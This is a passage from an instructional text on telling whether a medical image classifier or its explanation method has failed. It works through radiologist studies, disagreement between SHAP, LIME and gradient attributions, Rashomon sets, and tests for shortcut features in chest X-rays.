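The model is one possible source of the failure. Only 57 of the 674 films in the validation set were positive, so a rule that always answered "no" would have been right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for the classifier. The classifier was still more useful than that rule because it found 46 of the 57 positive films. But 127 of its 173 positive outputs were false alarms, and the study reports no test of whether the classifier relied on shortcuts.

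The first radiologist rejected 57 correct outputs, which the classifier's errors can't directly explain. The 2026 paper suggests that those errors had lowered the radiologists' trust in the classifier's later outputs. Because the films came in random order, the researchers could test this by checking whether rejections became more frequent during the session. Sokol and Vogt warn more generally that a model's quality can distort the evaluation of its explanations.

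The explanation method may also be at fault. According to the 2024 paper, Grad-CAM can misplace the highlighted area when it stretches its coarse map over the image. The researchers used it anyway, partly because they thought some wrong explanations would make the test more realistic.

The display may also have contributed. The screen showed only pixels above a chosen level of importance, and trust fell when that level was lowered to show more pixels. This is close to the fifth step of the procedure, but the content did not stay fixed, because showing more pixels also reveals more of the explanation. The radiologists trusted so few outputs that the trend is based on only a handful of answers.

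Follow-up questions to the radiologists did not establish whether the model or the explanation had failed. In one case, both radiologists saw the disease that the classifier had found, but the first had rejected the screen, which suggests a problem with the heatmap or its display. In another, the rejected output was wrong. In a third, the two radiologists disagreed about whether the patient was ill, so their beliefs affected whether they trusted the system. The researchers also suspected a bias against AI.

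The team therefore returns to phase 0 without knowing whether the model, the explanation method, or both failed. Nobody measured whether the heatmaps were faithful, and the robustness score is no substitute, since a heatmap that never changes is perfectly robust. The team would have learned more by asking the radiologists about the output and the heatmap separately, and by showing them some films without a heatmap. If the radiologists had rejected just as many outputs without heatmaps, the heatmaps could not have been the main reason for the rejections.

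### Methods that disagree

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of one network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. The plain gradient ranks a measure of family history highest, while SHAP ranks blood glucose highest. LIME and Integrated Gradients count the patient's body mass index of 31.3 as evidence for diabetes, but SHAP counts it as evidence against.

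Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem. One way to measure it is to compare the features that two methods rank highest. If one method lists glucose, body mass index and age, and another lists glucose, age and blood pressure, they share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only glucose has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

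Low agreement between methods doesn't prove that one has failed, because they may measure different things. SHAP compares the patient with an average. If the average body mass index in the data is slightly above this patient's 31.3, SHAP can give the patient's index a negative value even though a higher index raises the model's prediction of diabetes. The gradient measures how the prediction would change if the index changed slightly, so it could be positive for the same patient.

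The tester should therefore write down what each method's explanation implies, in terms that an experiment can check. If two explanations imply incompatible results for the same change, at least one is wrong, and the tester can make that change to find out which. If the implied results are compatible, the reader may have wrongly expected every method to address the same question.

### Equally accurate models that reason differently

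The two classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied scored 80.45% and 81.60% average precision on horses, a difference that was not statistically significant, but only one relied heavily on the source tag. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set.

If a hospital retrains its classifier and the heatmaps change, the explanation method may be unstable or the new model may use different features. The hospital can tell these apart by making the same edits to the films for both versions and comparing how the predictions change. If removing a mark from the films affects only the old version's predictions, the heatmaps changed at least partly because the model did.

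A control model is a retrained copy that may use different features from the original classifier, so testing on it can help evaluate the explanation method but reveals little about the original. To check which features the original uses, the hospital still has to change the films and watch how the original's output responds.

How testers score explanations of the control models also matters. Rawal and colleagues consider two models with similar predictions. The first gives its two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.5 and 0.3, so the first feature matters relatively less in the second model. An explanation method that ignored this difference would still pass if testers scored only the order or sign of the features. Control models should therefore differ in which feature matters most, or testers should also compare the sizes of the attributions.

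### Joint failures

A model failure and an explanation failure can hide each other. If the classifier relies on the mark but the explanation method highlights the lung, the explanation looks right and nobody complains. A hospital that starts the diagnostic procedure only after a complaint will miss this case, so it should test every classifier for common shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives text annotations and patient position as examples.

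A successful repair to the model can also look like a failure if the explanation method has its own fault. Suppose the classifier relies on the mark, and the heatmap software highlights the corner of every film whatever the model does. The hospital edits the films to confirm that the mark affects the output, then retrains the classifier without it. The heatmaps still highlight the corner, so the hospital might conclude that the retraining failed. Repeating the edits would show that the classifier now ignores the mark and that the heatmap software has a separate fault.

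For the same reason, the hospital should change one thing at a time. If it installs a new classifier and a new explanation method together and the complaints stop, it won't know whether the old classifier or the old explanation method was at fault, and it may keep using the faulty one elsewhere.

### When the cause cannot be identified

Some shortcuts have no location in the image, so a heatmap cannot show them directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut and found that image sharpness and contrast differed between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays. If a classifier trained on these images used sharpness, a heatmap might highlight the edges of the ribs, and the reader could not tell whether the classifier was using the ribs or the sharpness of their edges.

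A tester could blur the sharper films and see whether the output changes. But blurring may also remove fine signs of disease, so a change could reflect either a shortcut or sound reasoning. The tester could also blur healthy films, which have no signs of disease to remove. If their scores also change, the classifier is responding to sharpness itself, though it might be using signs of disease too.

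The cause also remains unclear when two features always occur together, like the mark and the scanner texture in the earlier example. Only new or edited films that contain one feature without the other can show which one the classifier uses, but a texture that covers the whole film may be impossible to remove cleanly.

Limited access to the model can also be an obstacle. A hospital that can only send films to a supplier's server can edit the films and record the outputs, but it can't scramble the weights or train a copy on a planted mark. It could still establish that the classifier relies on a mark in the films, but it would know less about how the heatmap software behaves.

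When radiologists disagree about a diagnosis, as they did over one X-ray in the Palma study, a tester needs independent evidence, such as a laboratory test, to tell whether the model or the radiologist is wrong. The test would show whether the patient has COVID-19, but it might not show whether the disease is visible on the X-ray.
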